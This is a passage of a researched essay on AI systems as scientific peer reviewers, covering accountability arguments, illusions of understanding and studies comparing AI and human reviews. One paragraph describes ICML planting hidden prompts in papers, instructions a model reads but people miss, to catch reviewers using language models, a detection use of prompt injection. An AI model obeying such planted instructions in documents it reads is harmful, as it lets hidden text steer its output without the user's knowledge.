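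Defenders of the division therefore also want tools that let people select from more material. On IdeaHub, part of Tan and Liu's platform, scientists rate and discuss ideas from both people and AI, including ideas that have attracted little attention. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes software that helps people explore large collections of AI-generated papers, find common weaknesses and decide what to examine first. The Transmitter suggests letting agents explore one part of a dataset while keeping another part private to confirm their findings.

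Mo proposes that automatic checks cover everything, while people inspect random samples and flagged items and fully review high-stakes claims. Sampling can work well for common faults. In Mo's example, 1% of 10,000 AI-suggested compounds look good only because of quirks in the data. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of these, which could alert the laboratory if the inspector recognises the fault.

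Sampling is much worse at recovering good ideas that a filter has rejected. In the earlier example, the first checker rejects 9,410 hypotheses, five of them true. A random sample of 100 of these would include a true one only about 5% of the time. So when a machine makes the first cut, its rules largely determine what people can choose from. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that automated selection may favour problems that are cheap and easy to measure over uncertain, long-term work. DeBardeleben would give every ranking rule an institutional owner and reserve some laboratory capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the programme.

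## The view that judging science cannot be delegated

Some critics think people should keep judging research even if machines become better at it, but their reasons differ. Some believe a reviewer must be a member of the scientific community who can answer for a verdict. Others worry that scientists who rely on AI will stop understanding their own results without noticing. A third group sees no need for research that runs without people, however well it works. One can accept any of these arguments and reject the others, and each would justify a different restriction.

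### Whether a machine can be a peer

Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* that finding errors is only part of a reviewer's job. A peer also knows the field's disputes and fashions, and can see what an author was trying to do even where the paper fails. Language models have no stake in whether a finding is true, belong to no scientific community and "cannot be embarrassed to be wrong". Authors can question human reviewers and sometimes persuade them. Bhardwaj doubts that authors would try as hard to persuade a bot, and if they did not, review would improve papers less. It is also unclear whether the editor, the publisher or the company that sold the software should answer for a decision that a bot's report has in effect settled.

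The worry about accountability has a philosophical version, which applies to any AI tool whose workings nobody can follow. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that no scientist can check everything, so scientists depend on colleagues whose work they often lack the expertise to assess. Many philosophers hold that this takes trust, which is more than reliance because it can be betrayed, for example by a colleague who fakes data. Only someone who can take responsibility is capable of betrayal, so a climber can rely on a rope but cannot trust it in this sense. Readers of a journal trust its anonymous reviewers to be honest and thorough. Scientists may also rely on an instrument they do not understand, provided somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. But nobody fully grasps how a large neural network reaches its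 outputs, so on Koskinen's account there is nobody to trust. Koskinen concludes that philosophers cannot yet explain how science that depends on such networks fits with their account of trust, which is a weaker claim than that nobody should believe it.

Bhardwaj's argument rules out letting a machine decide whether a paper belongs in the scientific literature, but not letting one look for mistakes. If software finds an error in a calculation, a person can check it, and then it doesn't matter that the software has no reputation to lose. Better models would not weaken the argument, because it does not depend on how accurate they are. Bhardwaj would let AI "help with the paperwork" but warns that it is hard to limit AI to that role, since an editor may come to rely on an AI-generated score and a reviewer may submit an AI-drafted report with few changes. AAAI's rule for 2027 formally respects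 this limit by not counting the AI review towards the decision, but whether the limit holds in practice largely depends on how much that review sways the people who decide.

*A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) makes a similar distinction and raises the question of whether a paper would still need a second and third reviewer if software did the verification and one human expert judged significance and guarded against the software's biases. The NeurIPS data suggest that it would. By Cortes and Lawrence's estimates, averaging three reviewers' scores cuts the share of private opinion in them from about half to about a quarter (0.42/(1.28 + 0.42) ≈ 0.25). Those scores combined correctness with significance, and opinions about significance alone may well vary more.

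Human review often falls short of the conversation that Bhardwaj describes. The NeurIPS committees that disagreed so much about which papers to accept were made up of peers. Bhardwaj concedes that reviewers can be petty and their reports nonsensical. Journals such as *Science* adopted peer review in the mid-twentieth century to manage editors' workload (Lee, 2026, *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*), not to hold a conversation.

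Still, many reviewers hold the ideal. Researchers interviewed for *Beyond Detection* (2026) often described reviewing as a responsibility that includes mentoring authors and caring about their work, and some feared that colleagues who used AI would feel less accountable for their reviews. Bhardwaj proposes investing in human reviewers through training, recognition and realistic expectations. This may well improve the quality of reviews, but it will not by itself meet the demand for them.

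### Who answers for a machine's report

Institutions could instead make a named person answer for what the machine writes. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that whether a reviewer used AI matters less than whether somebody takes responsibility for the resulting judgement. A reviewer may pass on a criticism a model wrote, as long as the reviewer has assessed it independently, agrees with it and could defend it. Ye wants institutions to identify the points where a person must be able to do this, such as the assessment of novelty and the final recommendation.

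In 2026, ICML banned language models on one of its two review tracks. It looked for violations with hidden prompts, instructions that a model would read but a person would probably miss, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. Ye points out that detecting AI use this way shows little about which judgements the reviewers had delegated, or whether they could have defended those judgements.

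Koskinen would object that nobody can take full responsibility for a system that nobody understands. Peters (2024) replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that people often take responsibility for things they don't understand. Parents do not know what goes on in a three-year-old's brain, yet the law commonly makes them liable for the damage the child does. Scientists are opaque too, even to themselves, and the reasons they give for a conclusion may be rationalisations. By Koskinen's standard, even scientists could not take responsibility for their own work. Peters proposes a weaker standard, under which people can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably.

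*Of opaque oracles*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, uses AlphaFold 2 to make a related point. Nobody can say everything the network learned in training, but scientists can rely on it if trustworthy researchers have properly tested its reliability. This reply works best for the part of reviewing that Bhardwaj would already hand over, because researchers can plant errors in papers and count how many an AI reviewer finds. It is much harder to test an AI's judgment of whether a paper matters.

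A journal that buys an AI reviewer also has much less control over it than Peters's standard requires, because another company designed and trained the model. An editor who signs for its reports anyway may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for a machine's failure because they were nearest to it. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026) describes the opposite danger, a responsibility gap in which no one is fully responsible. A machine cannot be accountable, and people who had no training or could not have checked the result are not fully to blame.

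Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to answer for the AI-assisted parts of the work. But a guarantor needs the skills to check those parts, and they fear that researchers will lose these skills as they hand over routine tasks, especially if AI eliminates the junior jobs in which people learn them. For this reason, they would let scientists decide to keep some entry-level work for trainees. They also think scientists might decide not to fully automate decisions about funding and publication.

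Authors must also be accountable. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that an AI system cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible, and that the scientists who use one must therefore supervise it, disclose what it contributed and answer questions about the work. The *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* is a pledge by reviewers to decline papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated, because such prose gives them less reason to assume that the authors chose their claims deliberately and are ready to defend them.

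### Results without understanding

Even if someone takes responsibility for a machine's report, it could still leave scientists understanding less. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of a science in which "we produce more but understand less". They worry about illusions of understanding, in which people believe they understand more than they do.

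In an illusion of explanatory depth, a scientist builds a model that predicts a phenomenon with, say, 97% accuracy and mistakes that accuracy for an explanation, although the model may bear little relation to the process that produced the data. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. In an illusion of objectivity, they believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or can represent every point of view, when it reflects its developers and training data.

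Messeri and Crockett link the illusions of breadth and objectivity to what they call scientific monocultures. Growing a single crop is efficient, but it leaves the whole field open to the same pest. A monoculture of knowing arises when researchers favour the questions and methods that suit a popular tool. Something similar happened when social scientists began running more studies online, and questionnaires, which are easy to put on a website, became more common than measures of behaviour. A monoculture of knowers arises when one standpoint, here the one that AI can express, displaces those of people with different training and experience. For example, if a few models replaced thousands of reviewers, a blind spot they shared could affect every paper.

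Lee gives an example of a choice that is easy to miss in an apparently objective tool. In 2020 a team published machine-learning models that predicted whether studies would replicate. The models were right 65% to 78% of the time, while prediction markets and surveys of researchers were right about 50% of the time in other projects. The team had trained the models on the verdicts of people who repeated 96 psychology studies, but there are several ways to decide whether a study has replicated. In the project that supplied those verdicts, the people who repeated the studies judged that 39% had replicated. When researchers instead pooled the original and new data, 68% showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

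A policymaker deciding how much to trust a finding may need the pooled measure but would get a score based on the other one. Lee proposes that scientists debate what each tool measures and which purposes it suits, as they debate methods and evidence, instead of treating the tools as arbiters.

The evidence for the illusions is indirect. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon felt they understood it better themselves. In another, students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated their own knowledge. Neither experiment studied scientists using AI in their own fields, and Messeri and Crockett leave open whether expertise protects against the illusions. They also argue that better models will not remove the problem. That seems right for the illusion of explanatory depth, because the mistake is the user's,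 but it is less convincing for the illusion of exploratory breadth, since a tool that can test more kinds of hypothesis leaves fewer out.

How much understanding science loses will depend largely on whether people study what machines find. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They think scientists would still want to know how it did so. Krenn's own attempts to understand computer-generated designs have had mixed results. In 2017 his group learned a new way to entangle photons from a computer's design. More recently, Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than human designs. They could confirm this by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they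 still could not see why the designs worked.

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory that lets them recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. This test helps to separate real understanding from the illusion of it. Krenn's team could not do this for the detectors, so they lacked understanding, but they knew that they lacked it. His group has also built a program, Theseus, that displays designs for quantum experiments as simplified graphs. The researchers saw at once from one of these graphs why the design worked, and could extend it to more complex systems. So people can also build research machines partly to help scientists understand.

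Messeri and Crockett's argument therefore counts against treating a good prediction as an explanation, and against replacing many different judges with one. It does not rule out discovery by machines, and they say they do not oppose all use of AI in research. Many people who use science would also accept results that nobody understands. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism, and a more sensitive detector would pick up fainter gravitational waves whether or not physicists understood the design. But understanding helps people foresee where a result will stop holding. Walker (2025) points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* that AlphaFold works well for proteins made of the 20 or so amino acids found in life on Earth, but lacks the data to handle the hundreds found in meteorites. A theory of how proteins fold might carry over to those.

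### Whether science is more than a method

Walker, a physicist and astrobiologist, thinks the dispute about AI scientists depends on what science is. She sees science as the way a society settles on shared descriptions of the world. If it were instead a method of observing, forming hypotheses and testing them, automation would seem inevitable. In her view, peer review is a debate in which scientists help shape how new work enters the literature, and people who want to automate it have mistaken it for fact-checking.

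Her main example is gravity. In Ptolemy's model the planets moved in small circles while travelling around the Earth in larger ones, and astronomers could improve its predictions by adding more circles. Walker argues that scientists moved to Newton's theory because it explained more, covering both falling objects and the motions of the planets, not because it predicted better. She expects AI to play a large part in what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the refinement of an existing framework. Recognising that a framework is inadequate and building a new one are, in her words, "so far, uniquely human".

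Walker also says that AI will "certainly not" replace scientists, which does not follow from a limit that holds only so far. The stronger claim is safe if science is by definition a negotiation among people. But then it is not a prediction about what machines will be able to do. A machine could make the discoveries that Kitano hopes will win a Nobel Prize, and Walker could still say that it was not doing science. Another of her arguments cuts both ways. She follows the physicist David Deutsch in holding that brains and computers can in principle compute the same things, and infers that AI will not be "more than human" in its ability to explain the world. By the same reasoning, it need not be less. (She adds that the limits of computation do not apply to individual human minds, which is a much more contentious claim.)

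Her account is a good reason to keep people in debates over which theories and concepts to adopt, but no reason to have them check calculations.

### Whether anyone needs autonomous research

In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) argues that we do not need AI tools that plan and carry out research for themselves. Supporters say these tools will speed up discoveries that improve health. Hosseini replies that science improves health only when it serves human values, which people disagree about and cannot easily turn into rules for a machine. He adds that an opaque system's results may be hard to evaluate. He also objects that estimates showing autonomous research to be cheaper often omit the cost of developing the systems, the environmental damage, and the people needed to supervise the work and redo it when it goes wrong. He thinks we already know enough to act on climate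 change but lack the necessary policy and conservation.

These replies vary in strength. The one about climate change is persuasive for cutting emissions, but it does not apply to a disease that nobody knows how to treat, because treating it requires new knowledge. The reply about health shows that people would need to check autonomous research, but it does not show that patients could do without that research. Whether autonomous research saves money once all costs are counted is an empirical question, and the answer could change as the systems improve.

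Hosseini would have people do the science and AI systems verify and strengthen it, an arrangement he calls "AI in the loop". This nearly reverses Tan's proposal, in which machines produce research and people evaluate it. It also has machines look for errors, a task that Bhardwaj's argument does not rule out for them.

Hosseini's question is about policy, so someone could agree with Kitano that machines will be able to do everything a top scientist does and still agree with Hosseini that they should not. Hosseini and colleagues give two precedents for declining to automate something a machine could do. Schools still teach children to write by hand, although typing is faster, because handwriting better supports their development. Many people also believe that decisions to kill are too dangerous to leave to machines.

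A policy on research would have to specify how much autonomy AI may have. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Research, and Human Values* distinguishes AI tools under direct human control, partly autonomous agents under supervision, and future systems that would do research without supervision. A funder could refuse to pay for unsupervised research and still allow supervised agents, though Hosseini's objections to opaque results and hidden costs apply to supervised agents too.

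## Are AI reviews as good as human reviews?

Objections like Bhardwaj's apply however good AI reviews are. Several teams have tested how good they are by comparing them with human reviews of the same papers. In one study the human reviewers did better, and in another they did not win a single comparison. The results are hard to compare because the studies used different models, different kinds of human reviewer, from unpaid volunteers to well-paid experts, and different judges to decide which reviews were better.

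### What authors and committees thought

The largest trial was the AAAI-26 pilot in the autumn of 2025. Biswas and colleagues, who ran it, had found that simply asking a language model to review a paper does not produce a good review, so they built a system that examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. At each stage the model received the prompts and findings from the earlier ones. It could run Python code to check the evaluations and mathematics, and search for related published work to assess significance. The system then drafted a review, checked it for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and revised it. Another automatic check looked for problems such as text that revealed the authors' identities, and a person inspected possible problems.

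The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits. Every AI review was clearly labelled, gave no score or recommendation, and was provided in addition to at least two human reviews.

Authors and committee members could then take a survey, rating their agreement with statements about the reviews from −2 to 2. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the reader had not considered (0.61). Human reviews scored better on the other three, as respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

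Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught (14.0% disagreed), and 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a human would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. This suggests that most did not simply defer to the AI, although people do not always notice what has influenced them.

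The survey has two serious weaknesses. Everyone knew which review came from a machine, and people chose whether to respond. The 575 responses from authors about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers, and those authors may have been unusually pleased or annoyed. AI also had a larger advantage among authors than among committee members, who use the reviews to reach a decision.

A survey in the life sciences was less favourable to AI reviews. *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026) surveyed researchers who had received both AI and human reviews of their manuscripts. They overwhelmingly preferred to use AI to check their own work before submission rather than to replace human reviewers. They also rated the human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, according to the computational biologist Heng Li in *Is AI review better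 than human review?* (2026). One of the organisations behind the survey, q.e.d Science, builds AI tools for assessing research, so the result does not serve its commercial interests.

The two surveys disagree less than they seem to. An author can find an AI review more thorough than a human one and still not want it to replace the human. The surveys also cover different fields. AAAI's authors work on AI, and many of their papers contain mathematics or code that a model can check by running a program, while a biologist may mainly want to know whether an experiment supports the conclusion.

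### Rating one criticism at a time

A long, fluent review can make a good overall impression even if many of its criticisms are wrong. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore split reviews into individual criticisms, each about one aspect of a paper. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences, and most had appeared in *Nature Communications*.

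The human reviews were the official first-round reports, which the journals had made public. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all leading models in late 2025. Each worked as an agent that could search the web and read the manuscript, supplementary files and code. Kim and colleagues gave the agents the version of the manuscript posted before review, and blocked the publishers' websites so the agents could not find the final paper or the human reports.

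Scientists with expertise in the paper's subfield rated each item in three steps:

1. **Correctness.** Does the problem really exist in the paper, and does the reviewer state it clearly? An item that fails gets no further ratings.
2. **Significance.** A correct item scores 2 if fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if it is marginal, such as a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out.
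3. **Evidence.** If the item scores at least 1, do the quotations or references that come with it support it sufficiently?

Kim and colleagues call an item fully positive if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has sufficient evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper, which gives two standards for comparison. The figures are averages across papers.

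| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the best human (p = 0.009). The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human, and all three scored clearly higher than the worst human.

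These percentages are shares of each reviewer's criticisms, and the best humans made many more criticisms. The AI reviewers could make at most five per paper, while the human reviews had no limit and averaged almost nine. The scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms from top-rated humans and 259 to those from GPT-5.2. An author with the best human review therefore got about twice as many good criticisms as one with a GPT-5.2 review, but also more poor ones. The limit may also have helped the AI reviewers by making them pick their strongest points, although the fully positive share did not fall when Kim and colleagues raised the limit from five to 15 for a newer model, GPT-5.4. The share went from 93.8% to 95.5%, but an AI judge gave the ratings in that test.

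The AI reviewers' advantage also depends on ratings of significance, which the scientists agreed on least. When two scientists rated the same item, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time but on its significance only 59.9% of the time. GPT-5.2 did less well when the scientists compared whole reviews. They judged that it matched or exceeded the best human review on 48.6% of papers, and that the other two models did so on about three in ten. This is a demanding standard, since most papers had three human reviewers and an author cannot count on getting the best one.

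### Where AI reviewers go wrong

The scientists left 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviews, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 types. The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI reviewer did not know what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2, for instance, criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that they were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because researchers at CERN keep such information internally and nobody expects them to publish it. (Someone who disliked that custom might side with the machine.)

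In another 46 comments, scientists said the AI reviewers' demands were too harsh or went beyond the paper's scope. In 37 cases the AI reviewer said something was missing that was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air pollution study had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described a calibration procedure for that purpose. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the amount of material an agent reads. When it has read more than it can hold at once, it summarises the material and loses details. Other scientists complained that reviews were vague or wordy, or that the three AI reviewers repeated one another.

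The 132 comments about strengths mostly praised work that human reviewers often skip because it takes so long. Scientists most often mentioned checks of statistics and methods (45 comments), then inspection of the authors' code (28). In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 was the only reviewer to notice that an equation in the text did not match the algorithm. The expert was impressed that it had looked at the code, and admitted to not regularly doing so because it takes time.

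AAAI's participants described similar problems. Li reports that their written comments most often criticised the AI reviews for poor judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. Length is the easiest to fix, and Biswas and colleagues suggest stricter limits on output. Getting an AI to judge which criticisms matter in a particular field is harder, because much of that knowledge never appears in papers or reviewer instructions.

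### AI against paid experts

A machine could beat unpaid and often rushed reviewers without matching people at their best. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) therefore compares AI with a higher standard of human review. (Gary King directs Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science and is not the King who led the Adam project.) The institute's rapidPeer service pays outside experts to review draft papers before their authors submit them to a journal. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice, and a good review improves their chances of being hired again. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

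King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review all 124 eligible manuscripts from 2019 to 2026, which had received 134 human reviews. The model reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it got the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the tuned condition, it got a prompt written for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

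GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, was the AI judge that decided which of two reviews was better. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) explains that the judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and that a review won only if the judge chose it both times. Using both orders matters because a model's choice can depend on which text it reads first.

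*Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose the tuned AI review over the human one in 132 of 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed with the order of the reviews, so no human review won. A figure in the paper appears to show the AI review winning all 134, and the paper does not explain the difference. King and Worthington had expected AI to win only in some areas and some of the time.

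According to Sina's Chinese-language article *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), AI reviews averaged 8.7 out of 10 overall and human reviews 6.0. The gap was much wider for figures and tables (7.6 against 3.0), which many human reviewers did not mention, and for sources (9.6 against 4.7). Much of the lead on sources came from web search, since without it the AI review won only 62% of the comparisons in that area.

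Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former editors of leading journals preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 comparisons. Each editor compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing that one review in each pair was written by AI.

King has an interest in the outcome because he helped create rapidPeer, as he and Worthington disclose. But the result doesn't make the service look good, since its main product is human reviews.

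### Whether the judges were fair

Li objects that AI judges tend to favour AI reviews because models think alike. King and Worthington anticipated this and ran several checks, which Sina reports. They had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in the style of an AI without changing the arguments. None of the rewritten reviews won, and their average score fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. In the 44 pairs of similar length, the AI review won every time. They also alternated Claude and GPT models as reviewer and judge, and AI reviews won more than 90% of the 416 comparisons whichever model was judging.

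The first two checks are good evidence that AI did not win because of its style or the length of its reviews. But models may also share an idea of what a good review should contain. Neither these checks nor swapping the judges rules this out, since every judge was a language model. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that an AI model drew up the areas on which the judge compared the reviews. Scoring by area rewards reviewers who comment on everything. An expert who did not mention the figures because they were fine would still get a low score for figures.

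The former editors' judgments are better evidence on this point because they come from people. Li's second objection is that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, and EconoTimes reports that they had not read the manuscripts at all. Without the manuscript, an editor can see that a criticism is specific and well argued, but not whether it identifies the paper's real weakness. Erz notes that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects either. King and Worthington answered Li's second objection for the AI judge but not for the editors. In a later check, they gave the AI judge the full manuscripts, and it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

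The editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%), which Sina's article emphasizes. But GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI review, so the 87% probably just reflects how often the editors chose it too (26 out of 30 times). A judge that always picked the AI review without reading anything would have agreed with the editors just as often.

Erz also says the sample consisted almost entirely of quantitative papers, although King and Worthington say it included purely qualitative ones. They acknowledge that the result may not hold beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. Despite the title of his essay, Erz thinks language models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them to review his own drafts.

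### Who makes more mistakes

King and Worthington also checked whether the reviews were accurate. They split the human reviews and the matched AI reviews into separate claims about the manuscript, hid which review each claim came from, and had a model compare each claim with the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example if a reviewer complained that a paper had no robustness tests when section 5 described them. The model found errors in 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%) and in 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%). Nearly two-thirds of the human reviews contained at least one error, compared with 37% of the AI reviews.

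An AI model did the checking here too, but its verdicts are easier to verify than a general preference. People rechecked 90 of them and agreed with 87. In the other three cases, the model had wrongly faulted Claude. King and Worthington also inserted 258 statements altered to contradict the manuscript, and the model caught them all. They found no invented sources among the 651 references with identifiers in the tuned AI reviews.

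This seems to conflict with the results of Kim and colleagues, whose scientists judged 13.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms incorrect, compared with only 7.7% for the best human reviewer of each paper. This may be partly because Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any model they tested. The human reviewers also differ, since the 7.7% covers only the best ones. The worst reviewers were wrong 20.9% of the time, more often than any AI model in the study.

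The two studies also count different things as errors. GPT-5.2 correctly wrote that the CERN paper left out certain details, so that claim would have passed King and Worthington's check. But the expert rejected the criticism because of how particle physicists work, which the manuscript did not mention. So AI reviewers may now misread papers less often than people do and still misjudge what a field requires. King and Worthington's check could not detect these misjudgments, which were the scientists' most common complaint in Kim and colleagues' study.

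### Reviews for medical journals

Journals also need advice on whether to publish a paper. AAAI's AI reviews gave no recommendation, and King and Worthington tested only how well a review helps the author. Turner accepts their result about helping authors but thinks an accountable person should still decide what a journal publishes.

Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, compared AI and human reviewers' recommendations with a cardiology journal's decisions on 20 accepted and 20 rejected manuscripts. The 77 human reviews had taken a median of 17 days, while language models reviewed each manuscript in two to six minutes. Guessing would have matched the journal's decision about half the time. The AI recommendation matched it for 67.5% of the manuscripts, and the majority human recommendation matched it for 71.9% of the manuscripts on which reviewers were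 not tied.

Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that AI is no worse than human reviewers on this measure, but 40 manuscripts are too few to show that. The data are compatible with AI being anywhere from 26 percentage points worse to 17 points better, according to a rough calculation that treats the two groups as independent. The comparison may also be biased in either direction. Journal editors normally read the human reviews before they decide, which makes the human reviewers more likely to match the decision. But the AI models worked in a mode designed for web research, and all 40 papers, including the rejected ones, have since been published. If some were already online, the models could have found where they had appeared. Kim and colleagues blocked publishers' websites to prevent this kind of leak.

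Two editors also scored the quality of the reviews without knowing which came from AI. Investigators had first rewritten all the reviews in a common format to hide their origin. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The AI reviews scored clearly higher on balance and precision, but not significantly higher on politeness.

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok reached the opposite conclusion about quality when they compared human reviews with ChatGPT's for another journal, BMJ Open. They judged that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context. According to King and Worthington, the study covered 119 articles, and the human reviewers made more detailed and varied substantive points. The result does not necessarily apply to AI reviewers in general, because a single chatbot given a simple instruction may well do worse than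 the systems that AAAI or Kim and colleagues built.

AI reviewers also vary greatly in how strict they are. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* covers 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology-related journals. Human reviewers initially chose to reject 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each chose to reject 2%. In the cardiology study, the AI reviews recommended rejection 41% of the time, slightly more often than the human reviews, and never recommended anything better than major revision.

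### Reviews that authors have to answer

Li's third objection is that no study has tested how AI reviews affect a normal review cycle. Journals usually require authors to answer every point a reviewer makes. AAAI let authors respond to the AI review if their paper reached the second phase, but it did not require a point-by-point reply. Authors can ignore a trivial comment if no reply is required, but answering it may take hours if an editor expects one. Li once saw an AI produce more than 30 points about a single paper. In a journal review, the thoroughness that respondents liked in the AAAI survey could become a burden.

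The burden on authors depends on the system. Kim and colleagues used an AI judge to rate criticisms from several publicly available reviewers. OpenAIReview averaged 18.6 criticisms per paper, about 58% of them rated fully positive, which would leave authors with roughly eight poor ones to answer. Kim and colleagues' own reviewer averaged 7.4, about 95% of them rated fully positive, which would leave fewer than one. They were testing their own product on their own benchmark, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the problem Li describes is not inevitable.

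Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not rate AI reviews above human ones. That is a fair reading of the survey by Lemberger and colleagues, but it is hard to reconcile with AAAI's survey, in which authors were the strongest supporters of AI reviews. His stronger point is that King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who received AI reviews went on to write better papers, even though improving papers is the main reason to give authors feedback.

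### The results by judge

| Who judged | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | King and Worthington | AI preferred in all 132 decided pairs |
| Former editors who had not read the papers | King and Worthington | AI preferred in 26 of 30 judgements |
| Cardiology editors | Zancanaro and colleagues | AI scored 13.2 out of 14, humans 11.4 |
| Experts in the paper's subfield | Kim and colleagues | Best AI reviewer had a larger share of good criticisms than the best human, but matched or beat the whole review on only 48.6% of papers |
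| Authors and committee members in AI | Biswas and colleagues | AI ahead on six of nine criteria |
| Authors in the life sciences | Lemberger and colleagues | Humans ahead except on clarity and politeness |

AI reviews beat human reviews by the widest margin when another AI was the judge, and by much less when experts had to assess each criticism against the paper. This doesn't establish that AI reviews look worse to more knowledgeable judges, because the comparisons also involved different human reviewers, fields and AI models. The subfield experts rated models from late 2025, while the AI judge and the former editors rated a newer model, so better models could account for some of the difference.

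A direct test would have subfield experts read the manuscripts and compare the newest AI reviews with those of paid experts, without knowing which were which. RapidPeer, which already surveys authors about their human reviews, could also ask them to make the comparison. Authors know their papers best, but they may prefer whichever review asks for less work, as Li concedes. Independent experts have no such incentive. Several would have to judge each pair, though, because Kim and colleagues' raters often disagreed about which criticisms were important.

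## What AI reviewers learn when they imitate human review

Having experts rate reviews is slow and expensive, so most developers have graded AI reviewers against the human reviews that conferences have published. Kim and colleagues point out that most evaluations treat those reviews as the gold standard. An AI reviewer graded this way gets credit for repeating human mistakes and loses credit for correcting them.

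### Scores, decisions and wording

Researchers use past human reviews, scores and decisions as targets for AI reviewers to imitate, either by training the AI on them or by grading it on how closely it matches them. According to *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026), a 2018 dataset called PeerRead made predicting acceptance a standard task. A program reads a paper and answers "accept" or "reject". Other early programs predicted reviewers' scores. *RubricReviewer* (2026) describes a later move to systems that write whole reviews, including language models further trained on human reviews. One of these, OpenReviewer, was trained on 79,000 reviews, according to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026).

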